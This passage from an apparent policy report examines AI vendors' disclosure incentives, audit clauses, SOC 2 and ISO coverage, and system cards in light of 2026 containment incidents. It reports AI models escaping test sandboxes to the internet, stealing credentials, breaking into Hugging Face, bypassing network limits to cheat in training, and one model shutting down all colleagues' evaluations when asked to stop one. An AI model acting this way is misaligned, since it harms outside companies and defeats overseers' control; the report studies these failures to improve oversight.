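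Disclosure is now free, but each vendor has only a one-half chance of knowing its own quality, and a vendor that doesn't know cannot prove its ignorance. Take 200 vendors. The 100 that do not know are silent, and their average quality is 50. The 100 that do know are spread evenly over the scale, so T of them fall below the threshold T and stay silent, with an average of T/2. The average quality of all silent vendors is therefore

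(100 × 50 + T × T/2) / (100 + T).

A vendor exactly at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this average must equal T. Multiplying out gives 5,000 + T²/2 = 100T + T², or T² + 200T = 10,000. The positive solution is T = 100 × (√2 − 1), or about 41.4.

The threshold is close to the 40 in the costly-disclosure example, but silence is worth about twice as much to the vendor, 41.4 instead of 20. About 141 of the 200 vendors are silent, and because only 41 of those are hiding anything, their silence looks less suspicious.

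This seems the better model for a vendor that has not yet found its own incident, which was Anthropic's position between April and July. OpenAI is harder to classify because some of its staff knew parts of the story weeks before its leaders apparently did. Smith suggests the model for drug trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders cannot predict. The timing of an internal investigation's results is similarly hard for outsiders to predict.

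The threshold depends strongly on how likely buyers think it is that the vendor knows. If that probability rises from 50% to 90%, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 24. Buyers become more suspicious of silence, so more vendors disclose. A customer who can establish that a vendor monitors all its tests therefore learns something useful even without seeing any results.

A vendor also chooses how hard to investigate its own quality, which the basic model ignores. *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency* (Lee and Marinovic, 2023) treats searching for information as a costly decision that managers make alongside the decision to disclose. In the example, a vendor that knows its quality gets about 58.6 on average, because it can publish good results and withhold bad ones, while a vendor that doesn't know gets 41.4. The vendor therefore gains from searching,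 provided it may stay silent afterwards. If vendors had to publish whatever they found, silence would mean only that a vendor didn't know its quality. Buyers would pay 50 to a silent vendor, and a search would also bring in 50 on average, so any cost of searching, or any fear of lawsuits, would discourage the vendor from looking. A rule that requires disclosure without also requiring a search could therefore lead vendors to search less.

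### Why a vendor might skip a precaution worth taking

Besides deciding what to disclose, a vendor decides how much to spend on containment. As an invented example, suppose a precaution costs $10 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious incident from 5% to 1%. An incident would do $500 million of harm to customers and other outsiders, but the vendor would pay at most $50 million of it.

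| | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm to society | $25 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| Expected liability of the vendor | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |

If a precaution costs a vendor 10 million dollars and benefits society by 20 million but saves the vendor only 2 million, the vendor skips it. It might do this fully aware of the risk and without ill will.

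The vendor breaks even when an incident costs it 250 million dollars, since four percentage points of 250 million is 10 million. Liability doesn't have to cover the whole harm, but in this example it would have to be five times the cap. If outsiders trace only half of all incidents to the vendor, the break-even figure doubles to 500 million. Two organisations had not noticed Claude models in their systems, which suggests that some incidents do go untraced.

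A customer could pay for the precaution instead. But if the harm would fall evenly on 1,000 customers, the precaution is worth only $20,000 a year to each, and each would rather let the others pay.

Paying the vendor for good results doesn't help much either. The chance of a year without an incident is 99% with the precaution and 95% without it, so an incident-free year is almost no evidence of care. An incident is much stronger evidence, since it is five times as likely without the precaution, but by then the harm is done. In the hidden-action model, it is therefore better to observe effort where possible. If a customer or auditor could verify the precaution, the contract could require it.

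Grossman suggests another solution for cases where quality is hard to verify but failure is easy to see, which is for the seller to give a warranty against failure. Covering the full 500 million would cost the vendor an expected 5 million a year with the precaution in place and 25 million without it. A careful vendor can therefore afford a warranty that a careless one cannot, and buyers should be suspicious of any vendor that offers less. This reasoning makes a liability cap a bad sign, which is probably too harsh, because Grossman assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the seller. A vendor's lawyers would answer that the harm depends partly on the customer's own security, and that one incident could bring claims from every customer at once. If every vendor has a cap, buyers can learn very little about any one vendor from it.

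### Reputation, large accounts and regulators

A vendor can lose much more from an incident than a court would award in damages. OpenAI's pause in training after the July incident was one such loss, and no contract capped it. In the example, the vendor would take the precaution if an incident cost it another 200 million dollars in delay, lost customers and new rules.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) built the standard model of reputation. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises the model as one in which sellers keep quality high to protect the profits they expect from future prices above their costs. The leading AI vendors expect enormous future sales, so this incentive could be strong. But it works only on incidents that customers hear about, so it gives vendors a reason to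 hide incidents as well as to prevent them. Reputation encourages vendors to disclose incidents only if customers punish a concealed incident more than a disclosed one.

Large customers may be able to get vendors to disclose more about containment. A bank or government department can ask several vendors about it directly before signing a contract, and refusing to answer looks worse than never having published anything. A false answer also carries more legal risk than silence.

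Fear of regulation could make disclosure more or less likely. A vendor might disclose problems early to show that it doesn't need new rules, or it might conclude from the US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 that visible problems hurt vendors, and stay silent.

### What would count as evidence

Both vendors disclosed bad news in July 2026. In the simple models, sellers volunteer good news and hide bad news, so these disclosures seem at first to be evidence against the models.

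OpenAI's disclosure is a weak test of the theory because Hugging Face had already published the break-in, so OpenAI was mostly choosing when to speak and how much to say. Anthropic had more choice, because the two victims it had reached had noticed nothing. Its behaviour fits the model in which a vendor may not know about an incident, because OpenAI's notice gave customers a reason to expect other vendors to search their records, which made continued silence more suspicious. But it fits concern for reputation or a sincere wish to warn people equally well, and two cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

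Disclosing a containment failure can also advertise a model's capability. Ding recalls that when Anthropic announced in April that an unreleased model had found serious weaknesses in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". This possible marketing benefit makes it harder to treat either July disclosure as proof of candour.

Managers in other industries also volunteer bad news more often than the simple models predict. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts, where unfavourable surprises are common, and found that disclosure costs were high on average but varied widely. A manager whose cost is low or negative will release bad news. Smith lists possible reasons, including fear of lawsuits over late disclosure and the value of a reputation for being forthcoming.

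Each explanation makes predictions that someone could check:

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence that would bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure is costly | Vendors that have clearly searched still withhold middling results, and publish more when publishing gets cheaper | Disclosures before and after a cheap or confidential reporting channel opens |
| The vendor may not know | Disclosures cluster after events that convince buyers that vendors have looked | How many other vendors publish record searches in the year after July 2026 |
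| Warnings help rivals | Developers that are further ahead warn less often | Unpublished test results, compared with public warnings by someone who can see both |
| The vendor bears little of the harm | Containment spending rises when liability does, and goes first to what customers can see | Monitoring of tests before and after liability terms change |
| Reputation | Customers leave after an incident, and more of them leave after a concealed one | Renewals and prices at both vendors since July 2026 |

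The gaps in both vendors' monitoring of evaluations, which customers never see, provide a little evidence on containment spending. But both companies had misjudged the risk, and that error explains the gaps about as well as weak incentives do. The liability example assumes that the vendor knows the odds are 5% and 1%, but in July neither company seems to have known its odds well.

Erlei and colleagues review several studies from other industries, which provide better data on what happens when buyers can see quality. Makers of healthier food tend to label it voluntarily while makers of unhealthy food often don't, which is the partial disclosure that the models predict. Mandatory labels then shifted demand. Prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and led more diners to choose those with better grades. Public report cards on health care changed what providers did, but also encouraged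 them to select patients by risk. If buyers graded a vendor on its number of incidents, it could similarly run easier tests or search its records less thoroughly.

The review notes that most of this evidence comes from comparatively simple goods that buyers experience for themselves. A diner who gets food poisoning can avoid the restaurant afterward, but a company can use an AI model for years without learning anything from that use about how the vendor contained its tests.

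## What standard contracts and audit reports let a customer inspect

Customers learn almost nothing about how a vendor contains its tests by using the product, and in the summer of 2026 the standard contracts and audit reports from OpenAI and Anthropic probably wouldn't have let them inspect a testing environment either, mainly because of what those documents cover. Both companies give business customers an audit right in their standard terms, but the contracts tie that right to customer data. Both also hire independent auditors to examine their controls (the technical measures and routines that protect systems and data) and share the results with customers, but the reports cover products.

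### Where the audit right comes from

The right comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a furniture retailer uses a vendor's AI model to summarise customer complaints, the retailer is the controller and the vendor is the processor. The retailer remains responsible for the data even though it is stored on another company's computers.

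Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract between a data controller and its processor. Under Article 28(3)(h), the contract must oblige the processor to give the controller all the information needed to show compliance with the article. The processor must also allow and assist audits, including inspections, by the controller or an auditor the controller appoints. OpenAI (2025) agrees to this in nearly the same words in clause 2.8 of its data processing addendum, in force since 1 January 2026, which commits it to "allow for and contribute to audits or inspections".

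The duties in Article 28 all concern personal data. The processor must follow the controller's instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, control any subcontractors who handle it, and delete or return it when the service ends. The audit right exists to check these duties, so it covers the systems where the vendor handles the customer's personal data and has no clear legal basis elsewhere. The right does not cover a test machine that holds only hacking exercises. A customer that sends the vendor only engineering drawings may have no audit right under the GDPR.

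This makes sense for a payroll firm or a web host, where the main danger to the customer is to its data. It fits AI vendors less well, because a model that escapes from a test can harm a company that never sent the vendor anything.

### The two vendors' clauses

Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) took effect on 24 February 2025. Customers accept it automatically when they accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. The table compares its main audit and breach terms with OpenAI's.

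| | OpenAI's addendum | Anthropic's addendum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may audit | The customer, or someone acting for it | The customer, or an outside auditor that has signed a confidentiality agreement |
| What the customer needs first | A reasonable written request, and a data protection law that requires the audit | A written request, and agreement with Anthropic on the start date, scope and duration |
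| How often | Once a year | Once every 12 months, or sooner if there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires it |
| Who pays | The customer | The customer, who also pays Anthropic's reasonable costs unless the law requires the audit or it follows a breach |
| Whether a report can replace an inspection | Yes, OpenAI may offer a summary of audit reports where the law permits | Anthropic supplies available reports on request, but has no stated right to offer them instead of an audit |
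| What happens to the findings | They are OpenAI's confidential information | The customer may use them only for regulatory audit requirements or to confirm compliance with the addendum |
| When the vendor must report a breach | Without undue delay after becoming aware of it | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours of becoming aware of it |

Anthropic's audit terms are somewhat better for the customer than OpenAI's. OpenAI allows an audit only "to the extent required by Data Protection Laws". Anthropic's clause has no such condition, so a customer not covered by those laws could still use it. Anthropic also allows an early second audit when something looks wrong. But Anthropic and the customer must agree on the scope, and Anthropic could argue that a testing environment without customer data falls outside it.

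For personal data leaving Europe, Anthropic's addendum gives priority to the EU's standard contractual clauses, which are template terms for such transfers. The clauses include their own audit right, but it also covers only the processing of the transferred data.

A customer that found a failure could not expect much compensation. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic provides the service "as is", limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes liability for lost profits and lost data. The customer can end the contract at any time by giving notice, which may be the more useful remedy.

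OpenAI's most recent audit clause is narrower than either of these. It appears in the *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum* (2026), published on 9 July, which applies to people on individual plans who publish websites through ChatGPT. They need reasonable grounds to suspect a violation before they can ask for anything, and OpenAI promises only to "reasonably consider" a request for an inspection. Business customers have different terms, so the clause doesn't show that OpenAI is tightening those. A similar condition in the business addendum would have ruled out an audit of the testing environment before July 2026, because nobody outside the company had grounds for suspicion until then.

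### A request made on 28 June 2026

On 27 June OpenAI's responders traced a security alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. Suppose the next day a German furniture retailer, unaware of this, invoked clause 2.8 and asked to inspect the environment where OpenAI tests its models. Most of the clause's conditions would only have delayed the retailer.

The retailer could easily have made the "reasonable written request" that the clause requires. But the clause sets no deadline for OpenAI's reply, and the break-in at Hugging Face began 13 days later.

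The contract allows audits "to the extent required by Data Protection Laws". The retailer has an audit right because the GDPR applies to it, but the audit is limited to what the GDPR requires, which is a check on the handling of personal data.

**"An appropriate confidentiality agreement".** If the two companies had none, they would have had to negotiate one first.

The retailer would have paid for its own auditors, because the contract puts audits at the "customer's sole expense." The contract also requires audits to be "minimally disruptive," so OpenAI could have objected to anything that interrupted its work, which might include stopping a test or letting outsiders search the logs of a busy research cluster.

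OpenAI's clause lets a customer inspect "no more than once per year", so a retailer that had already done so in January would have had to wait before inspecting again. Unlike Anthropic's clause, OpenAI's has no exception for signs of trouble.

The inspection must be **"necessary to confirm"** that OpenAI handles customer data as the addendum requires. This condition would probably have defeated the retailer's request. The addendum defines customer data as personal data that OpenAI processes for the customer to provide the service. If the testing environment held no such data, inspecting it was not necessary to confirm how OpenAI handled the retailer's data.

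The retailer's one good reply would have been to cite OpenAI's own security commitments. OpenAI promises to protect customer data with the security measures in its agreement, and the November 2024 version it publishes includes the "segregation of testing and production information system environments". An auditor can't confirm that two environments are separate by looking at only one of them, so the retailer could reasonably have asked whether any research system held credentials for customer systems or had a network route to them.

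That would have been a very good question, given the theft of secrets three weeks later, but it would have led the auditor only to the boundary between testing and production. The failure in June was instead at the boundary between the test machines and the internet, and the retailer's argument gave it no reason to inspect the package service or the agents' message board.

**"May instead make available to Customer a summary of the Audit Reports".** OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by sending a summary, if the law allowed it. Lawyers could dispute that, because Article 28 expressly mentions inspections. According to announcements on OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where customers download compliance documents, one report covered January to June 2025 and the next covered July 2025 to June 2026. The second period had not ended by 28 June, so the summary would apparently have described how OpenAI's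 controls had worked a year or more earlier.

Even if an auditor had got in and found the message board, the finding would have been OpenAI's confidential information, so the retailer could not have freely warned Hugging Face.

The same request to Anthropic might have gone a little further, because Anthropic promises in its addendum to maintain network separation between systems that process customer data and "development and testing environments". It still would not have revealed the open internet connection, which was in an environment belonging to Irregular, the outside testing firm. Anthropic's customers may audit its "applicable controls", but these probably do not cover a machine at another company that holds none of the customers' data.

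### When a vendor must report a breach

A duty to report breaches should be more useful than an audit right, because the customer doesn't need to suspect a problem first. But both addenda also define a reportable breach narrowly, as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of the customer's personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. A model escaping its sandbox and attacking another company does not meet this definition.

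If OpenAI is right that the incident had no impact on customer data, this clause did not require it to tell customers anything between May and August. The theft of credentials on 19 July does not change that, because stolen credentials put data at risk but nobody accesses the data until they use them.

The clause would not have helped affected Hugging Face users either. OpenAI's models read private rows of data on that platform, but OpenAI was not processing those rows on the users' behalf, so Hugging Face had any contractual duty to notify them.

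The notice period also starts only when the vendor becomes aware of a breach. Anthropic's 48-hour limit is firmer than OpenAI's "without undue delay", but Anthropic was unaware of its three incidents from April until late July. The date when OpenAI became aware is debatable. A customer disputing late notice would need the vendor's internal records to settle the matter, and the standard terms do not provide them.

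### How an auditor produces a SOC 2 report

OpenAI may offer audit reports instead of an inspection, so it matters what these reports cover. The main one is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), a format from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

The company's management first writes a description of the system, including where the system ends. It then chooses which of five sets of criteria to apply: security (which is compulsory), availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Management lists the controls it believes satisfy the criteria and signs a statement that the description is accurate. An accounting firm examines all this and gives an opinion.

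In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Much of the testing relies on samples. For example, the auditor might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check whether the company closed their accounts promptly. If two accounts stayed open for a month, the report would list this as an exception, usually with management's explanation.

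A report with exceptions can still carry a favourable opinion, so a customer needs to read past the first page. If the problems are serious, the auditor can qualify the opinion or give an adverse one. Control Institute's glossary entry *Auditor's Opinion* adds that even a favourable opinion does not certify that there were no breaches. The institute's related entry *Attestation Standards* explains that the result is an accountant's opinion on management's claims, so it is wrong to call a company "SOC 2 certified".

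Most companies show their SOC 2 reports only to customers, but METR, whose staff investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, has published one. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) covers a platform for running AI evaluations in sandboxes. So an accounting firm can examine an evaluation environment under SOC 2 if the audited organisation includes it in the system description.

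In the same report, METR's description included its evaluation machines, data stores, secrets management and alerting, but excluded "developer sandboxes and non-production accounts" and the controls of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts the platform. The auditor, Insight Assurance, assumed that those AWS controls worked and did not examine them. This was a Type 1 report, so the auditor judged the design of METR's controls as of 1 August 2025 and did not test them over time.

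METR's security commitments are mostly about keeping intruders out. They include detecting attacks "from users outside the boundaries of the system" and stopping unauthorised people from seeing information. Containing a model is the opposite task, because the possible attacker is already inside the system with permission. Under SOC 2, an auditor can test controls on outgoing traffic, but only if management lists them.

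An auditor's findings also depend on how management words a control. If OpenAI had listed the control "containers have no direct internet access" in June 2026, an auditor might have tested it and found no exception, even while agents were reaching the internet through the package service.

### ISO certificates and the Cloud Security Alliance

ISO certificates cover how an organisation manages a subject. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, covers policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and internal checks. A certification body audits these arrangements and issues a certificate, normally for three years with shorter audits in between. The certificate states its scope, but customers do not usually get a list of tests and exceptions like the one in a SOC 2 Type 2 report, so they see much less of the evidence.

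ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. Anthropic (2025) listed "rigorous testing and monitoring" of AI systems among the elements the framework covers when it announced its certificate from the certification body Schellman. OpenAI states on its *Security & privacy* page that its ISO 42001 system covers its "consumer and business AI products and models". These statements are the closest that either vendor's published scope descriptions come to the testing of models.

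Anthropic's certificate could not assure a customer that the company's tests were contained. A certifier would check that the company has a process for assessing the risks of its AI work and follows it, but would not usually check whether a particular container can reach the internet. Anthropic had held its certificate for over a year when its models entered outside companies' systems. That doesn't show that Schellman did poor work, since the open connection was in another company's environment and a certified process can still lead to mistakes.

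The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a public registry called STAR in which cloud providers report on their security. OpenAI writes that the registry "evaluated" its business products, but the badge on the same page reads "STAR Level One Self-Assessment", a level at which the company assesses itself. The alliance has also published the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls for AI systems, which OpenAI does not mention on that page. A buyer could use the catalogue to prepare questions for a vendor, whether or not the vendor has adopted it.

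### Which systems the reports cover

On 28 July 2026, a week after its first notice about the incident, OpenAI updated its list of the products that each audit covers. The list, *Product compliance status* (2026), contains eight business products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex and the API, but no research or testing systems. OpenAI's security page describes the audited systems as "the infrastructure supporting" its business products.

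A list of products does not show exactly which machines the auditor examined. Services that store secrets or control access to cloud systems, for example, may support both research and production, and agents obtained tokens for both kinds of service on 19 July. If a customer-facing product depends on a shared service, that service should arguably be part of the audited system. The system description in the full SOC 2 report should make this clear, but only customers with an account on the portal can read it. OpenAI does not state on its public pages whether any part of the testing environment was in scope.

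The pages also differ in places. OpenAI's security page lists three services under its ISO 27001 certificate, while the product list shows at least six products with that certification. A buyer should rely on the certificate itself, which OpenAI publishes.

Anthropic reveals even less about the scope of its audits. The support page that lists its SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates does not name the systems they cover. The best public description is in the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), which describes Claude as running in "Anthropic's SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". This suggests that the audit covered production and not testing, although the document is not explicit. Texas granted the certification on 9 April 2026, the same month as Anthropic's earliest containment failures, and it runs until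 April 2029.

Both vendors also commission yearly penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system, and both offer customers a summary. OpenAI's tests cover the services it sells, and Anthropic's cover systems that process customer data. Such testers normally look for ways into the product, so they would have had little reason to look for a way out of a sandbox.

A SOC 2 report also covers only a fixed period, and OpenAI's latest ended on 30 June 2026. That period includes the first escape to the internet on 26 May and the alert of 27 June, but not the outage, the break-in at Hugging Face or the theft of secrets on 19 July. If OpenAI keeps to twelve-month periods, customers won't see a report covering July 2026 until after June 2027.

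Even the May and June events may not appear in the current report. The AICPA requires management to describe significant incidents that resulted from failed controls, but only for the system that the report covers. If OpenAI left its research systems out of the system description, it could leave these events out too. OpenAI's customers should probably check the report if they have access to the portal.

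### How reliable the reports are

An audit report helps a buyer tell careful vendors from careless ones only if careless vendors have more trouble getting a good report. In 2026 there were new reasons to doubt that they do, at least at the cheaper end of the market.

*Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), published anonymously in March, accused the startup Delve, which sells software for preparing audits, of producing false evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them, and using firms that approved reports without proper checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that if the reports were flawed, the companies that relied on them might face liability and regulatory scrutiny. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), from the US law firm Jackson Lewis, concluded that customers should not treat a SOC 2 report as a box to tick. These are still allegations, and neither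 commentary offers independent proof of them.

An article in the Journal of Accountancy reported accountants' more general warnings that selling SOC audits in high volume could reduce the audits' quality and objectivity. KPMG pointed to a related problem, in which an auditor has a business relationship with the company whose software prepares the client for the audit. An auditor that gets clients through that company has a reason not to upset the company or the client. KPMG sells audits itself and has an interest in criticising cheaper competitors, but the conflict of interest it describes seems real.

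This evidence supports caution about unfamiliar auditors and suspiciously fast reports, but it does not give an error rate, and none of it concerns the auditors of OpenAI or Anthropic. Scope is the bigger problem for a customer worried about containment, because even a flawless audit of ChatGPT Enterprise would reveal almost nothing about the machines OpenAI uses to test its next model.

The AICPA has proposed new SOC 2 trust services criteria, which are open for comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). A second draft covers how management describes its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The second draft could matter more to AI customers if the final rules make vendors name the connected systems they have left out. The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting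 Company have also started a certification that they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A review of business risk may not include a developer's tests of unreleased models.

### What OpenAI requires of its own suppliers

OpenAI also buys from other companies, and its standard terms for these suppliers are much stricter than those it offers its own customers. The table compares OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) with its customer addendum and security measures.

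| | What a supplier owes OpenAI | What OpenAI owes a business customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information covered | Anything the supplier receives or collects for OpenAI | Personal data that OpenAI processes for the customer |
| What triggers a notice | An actual or suspected incident, including disruption | A breach leading to loss, alteration or disclosure of the data, or access to it |
| Deadline for notice | 48 hours | Without undue delay |
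| Logs | On request | No equivalent term |
| Inspection | Relevant books, records and facilities, on reasonable notice, during the contract and for a year afterwards | Once a year if the law requires it, or a summary of audit reports instead |
| Changes to systems | Advance notice of material changes that could affect OpenAI's information | Notice of new subcontractors that handle customer data |

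Suppliers must also promptly tell OpenAI about any vulnerability or emerging threat that "could compromise" their service or OpenAI's information. By contrast, OpenAI's duty to notify its customers begins only once something has happened to their data.

If OpenAI had owed its customers the same notice its suppliers owe it, the alert of 27 June might still not have required one, since nothing then suggested a threat to customer data. The theft of secrets on 19 July is a stronger case for notice. OpenAI would have struggled to rule out a suspected incident until it knew what those secrets gave access to, and a 48-hour deadline would have expired on 21 July. OpenAI published its first notice that day, but the notice did not mention customer data.

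Some of this difference is justified. OpenAI has far more customers than it could let into its buildings, and each inspection could expose information about other customers. A large supplier can presumably negotiate the standard terms too. As a buyer, OpenAI may inspect only what it reasonably needs to confirm that a supplier is following the security measures, most of which protect OpenAI's own information. But OpenAI could keep logs available, report suspected incidents and give notice of major changes without any customer visits, and it evidently considers these fair things to ask of a technology company.

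A vendor with rights over its suppliers can still miss a problem at one of them. Anthropic commits in its addendum to periodic risk assessments of its outside vendors, but the open connection at Irregular went unnoticed for about three months.

### Buying through a reseller

Many companies buy access to a model through a cloud platform or inside another company's software. Anthropic's website, for example, lists versions of Claude on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* states that customers who use Claude through a third-party platform are subject to that platform's terms. A contract generally binds only the companies that sign it, so these customers may audit the platform as far as the platform allows, but they have no audit right against Anthropic.

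European privacy law does not fill the gap. If the developer handles the customer's personal data for the platform, it is a sub-processor, and the platform must impose the same data protection duties on it by contract. The platform remains responsible to the customer and is the party that can enforce those duties. If the platform runs the model on its own servers and the developer never receives the data, the developer is not a sub-processor. This is better for privacy, but it removes the customer's only legal reason to ask the developer for an inspection.

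The same gap affects customers who buy directly from a vendor that outsources its testing. OpenAI and Anthropic must both tell customers about new sub-processors, and customers have 30 days to object at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic. But Anthropic defines a sub-processor as a company it engages to process customers' personal data. If a testing firm receives no such data, this clause doesn't require Anthropic to tell customers about the firm or let them object to it.

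Audit reports can have the same limits. A platform's SOC 2 report may exclude the model's developer, just as METR's report excluded AWS. METR reviews Amazon's audit reports at least once a year, so each company in the chain may be reading a report about the next company without inspecting that company itself.

A software company that builds on OpenAI's models could use its yearly audit right on behalf of its customers. But the results would be OpenAI's confidential information, and the company would need OpenAI's permission before showing them to a customer such as a hospital or law firm.

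## What vendors publish, and what tests of the released product add

A customer can read a vendor's publications without a contract, and it can test the product it pays for whenever it likes. The main publication is the system card, which a vendor releases with a model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. Vendors also publish safety frameworks describing how they will handle increasingly dangerous models. Both are mostly about the models, so a reader has to pick out details about the test machines from passages on other subjects, usually something a model did to those machines.

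### The Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, is more than 240 pages long. Anthropic had decided not to put the model on general sale, largely because of its hacking ability, and offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work.

The card describes a sandbox escape during a behavioural test of an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic was already using internally. The model controlled a sandbox computer that could reach only a few predetermined services, and a simulated user told it to try to escape and message the researcher running the test. It gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher, who was not expecting the message. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several public but hard-to-find websites.

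The simulated user asked for the escape, so it is better evidence of what the model could do than of what it would do unprompted. The postings are better evidence of the latter. Anthropic also limits the claim in a footnote, noting that the sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model and that the model did not show that it could reach its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

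A shorter passage about training should probably worry a buyer more, because there the model got out without being asked to. Anthropic used another Claude model to summarise several hundred thousand training episodes and found that Mythos Preview had sometimes got round network restrictions to download material that let it cheat on its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In 300,000 episodes, those rates would mean roughly 150 attempts and 30 successes. In every case Anthropic saw, the model used the connection only for its task.

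Anthropic also reports a check that failed. In February, it delayed wide use of the model by staff for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use by staff. Anthropic says its automated tests were poor at imitating long working sessions, and the worst behaviour was rare enough that a short test was likely to miss it. It counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and the model shut down all similar evaluations that anyone at the company was running.

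A buyer with questions about the testing environment could get these answers from the card:

| Question | What Anthropic disclosed |
| --- | --- |
| Could test machines reach the internet? | In the escape test, the machine was supposed to reach only a few services, which Anthropic does not name in its account |
| Had a model got out? | Yes, on request in one test and without a request in about 0.01% of training episodes |
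| Did anyone watch? | Anthropic reviewed a sample of training records and ran automated checks on staff use afterwards |
| Which safeguards were off? | Results are for the final model with safeguards unless Anthropic states otherwise, and some risk tests used a "helpful-only" version |
| Who else tested the model? | Government organisations and other outside groups, only some of them named |

An OpenAI customer reading this in April would have learned that a leading model could get from a restricted network to the open internet, seven weeks before OpenAI's agents first did so on 26 May. Although the customer would have learned nothing about OpenAI's own machines, that was enough to justify asking OpenAI whether the same thing could happen there. OpenAI might well have given a reassuring answer, since it says it had tested and validated its sandbox before the incident.

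The card also reported that an outside tester found Mythos Preview very good at escaping from sandboxes with known flaws or configuration mistakes, but that the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date one. Containment therefore depended on correct configuration. This warning applied to Anthropic itself, because that same month Claude models were getting online through the misconfigured environment at Irregular.

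Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts. The longest known gap between an incident and its discovery at Anthropic was therefore about seven months, rather than the three that Anthropic's first account implied. Even a completely honest system card in April could not have mentioned the January incident, because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

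### What the safety frameworks cover

Anthropic says in the card that its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits it to publish regular Risk Reports on its models. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how the new model's abilities and tendencies change the analysis.

This second duty applies only when a model is released, and it concerns the model itself. A model can escape from a test months before its release, or the vendor may never release the version that escaped. Anthropic also states that the policy's requirements did not lead to its most cautious decision about Mythos Preview, which was to keep the model off general sale.

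The Risk Reports come closer to what a buyer wants. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has one section on sandboxing and another on monitoring in training and evaluations. Each is about a page long, in an appendix to a chapter of more than 60 pages on misalignment. The published version has redactions, and Anthropic explains their scope. One of the two main models in the chapter is identified only as "Model 2", so a customer cannot tell from the name whether it will be using that model next year.

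Both vendors described their testing environments much more concretely after something had gone wrong. Anthropic admitted on 31 August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since built a classifier to detect a model probing its surroundings or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also disclosed that in April it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and, during the freeze, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

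OpenAI published similar commitments with its August report. For models of Astra's class, it requires monitoring wherever a model can use tools, including outside training and evaluation. These commitments are clearer than a general pledge to test responsibly, and an outsider with access could check them.

### Measuring how much vendors disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition of a Stanford-led ranking of AI developers, scores each company on 100 one-point indicators about how it built its main model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

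The fall probably overstates the change in behaviour, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and assessed several companies for the first time. The scores are also out of date for this comparison. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists the models behind them, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which are both much older than the models in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI submitted its own report for the index, but the index team had to prepare Anthropic's.

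The index is at best a rough guide to containment. Its questions about risks and how companies reduce them seem to come closest to the subject, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that the lowest scorers disclosed nothing in this area. But a company could presumably earn many of these points by describing its product's safeguards, without mentioning the network around its test machines. IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that IBM contains its tests better than Anthropic does.

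Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling to businesses are considerably more transparent than the rest. On questions about how they built their models, these four companies averaged about five times as many points as the other nine. Perhaps business customers ask for this information and get it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell to consumers, so the gap may exist because developers competing to build the most capable models have more secrets to protect.

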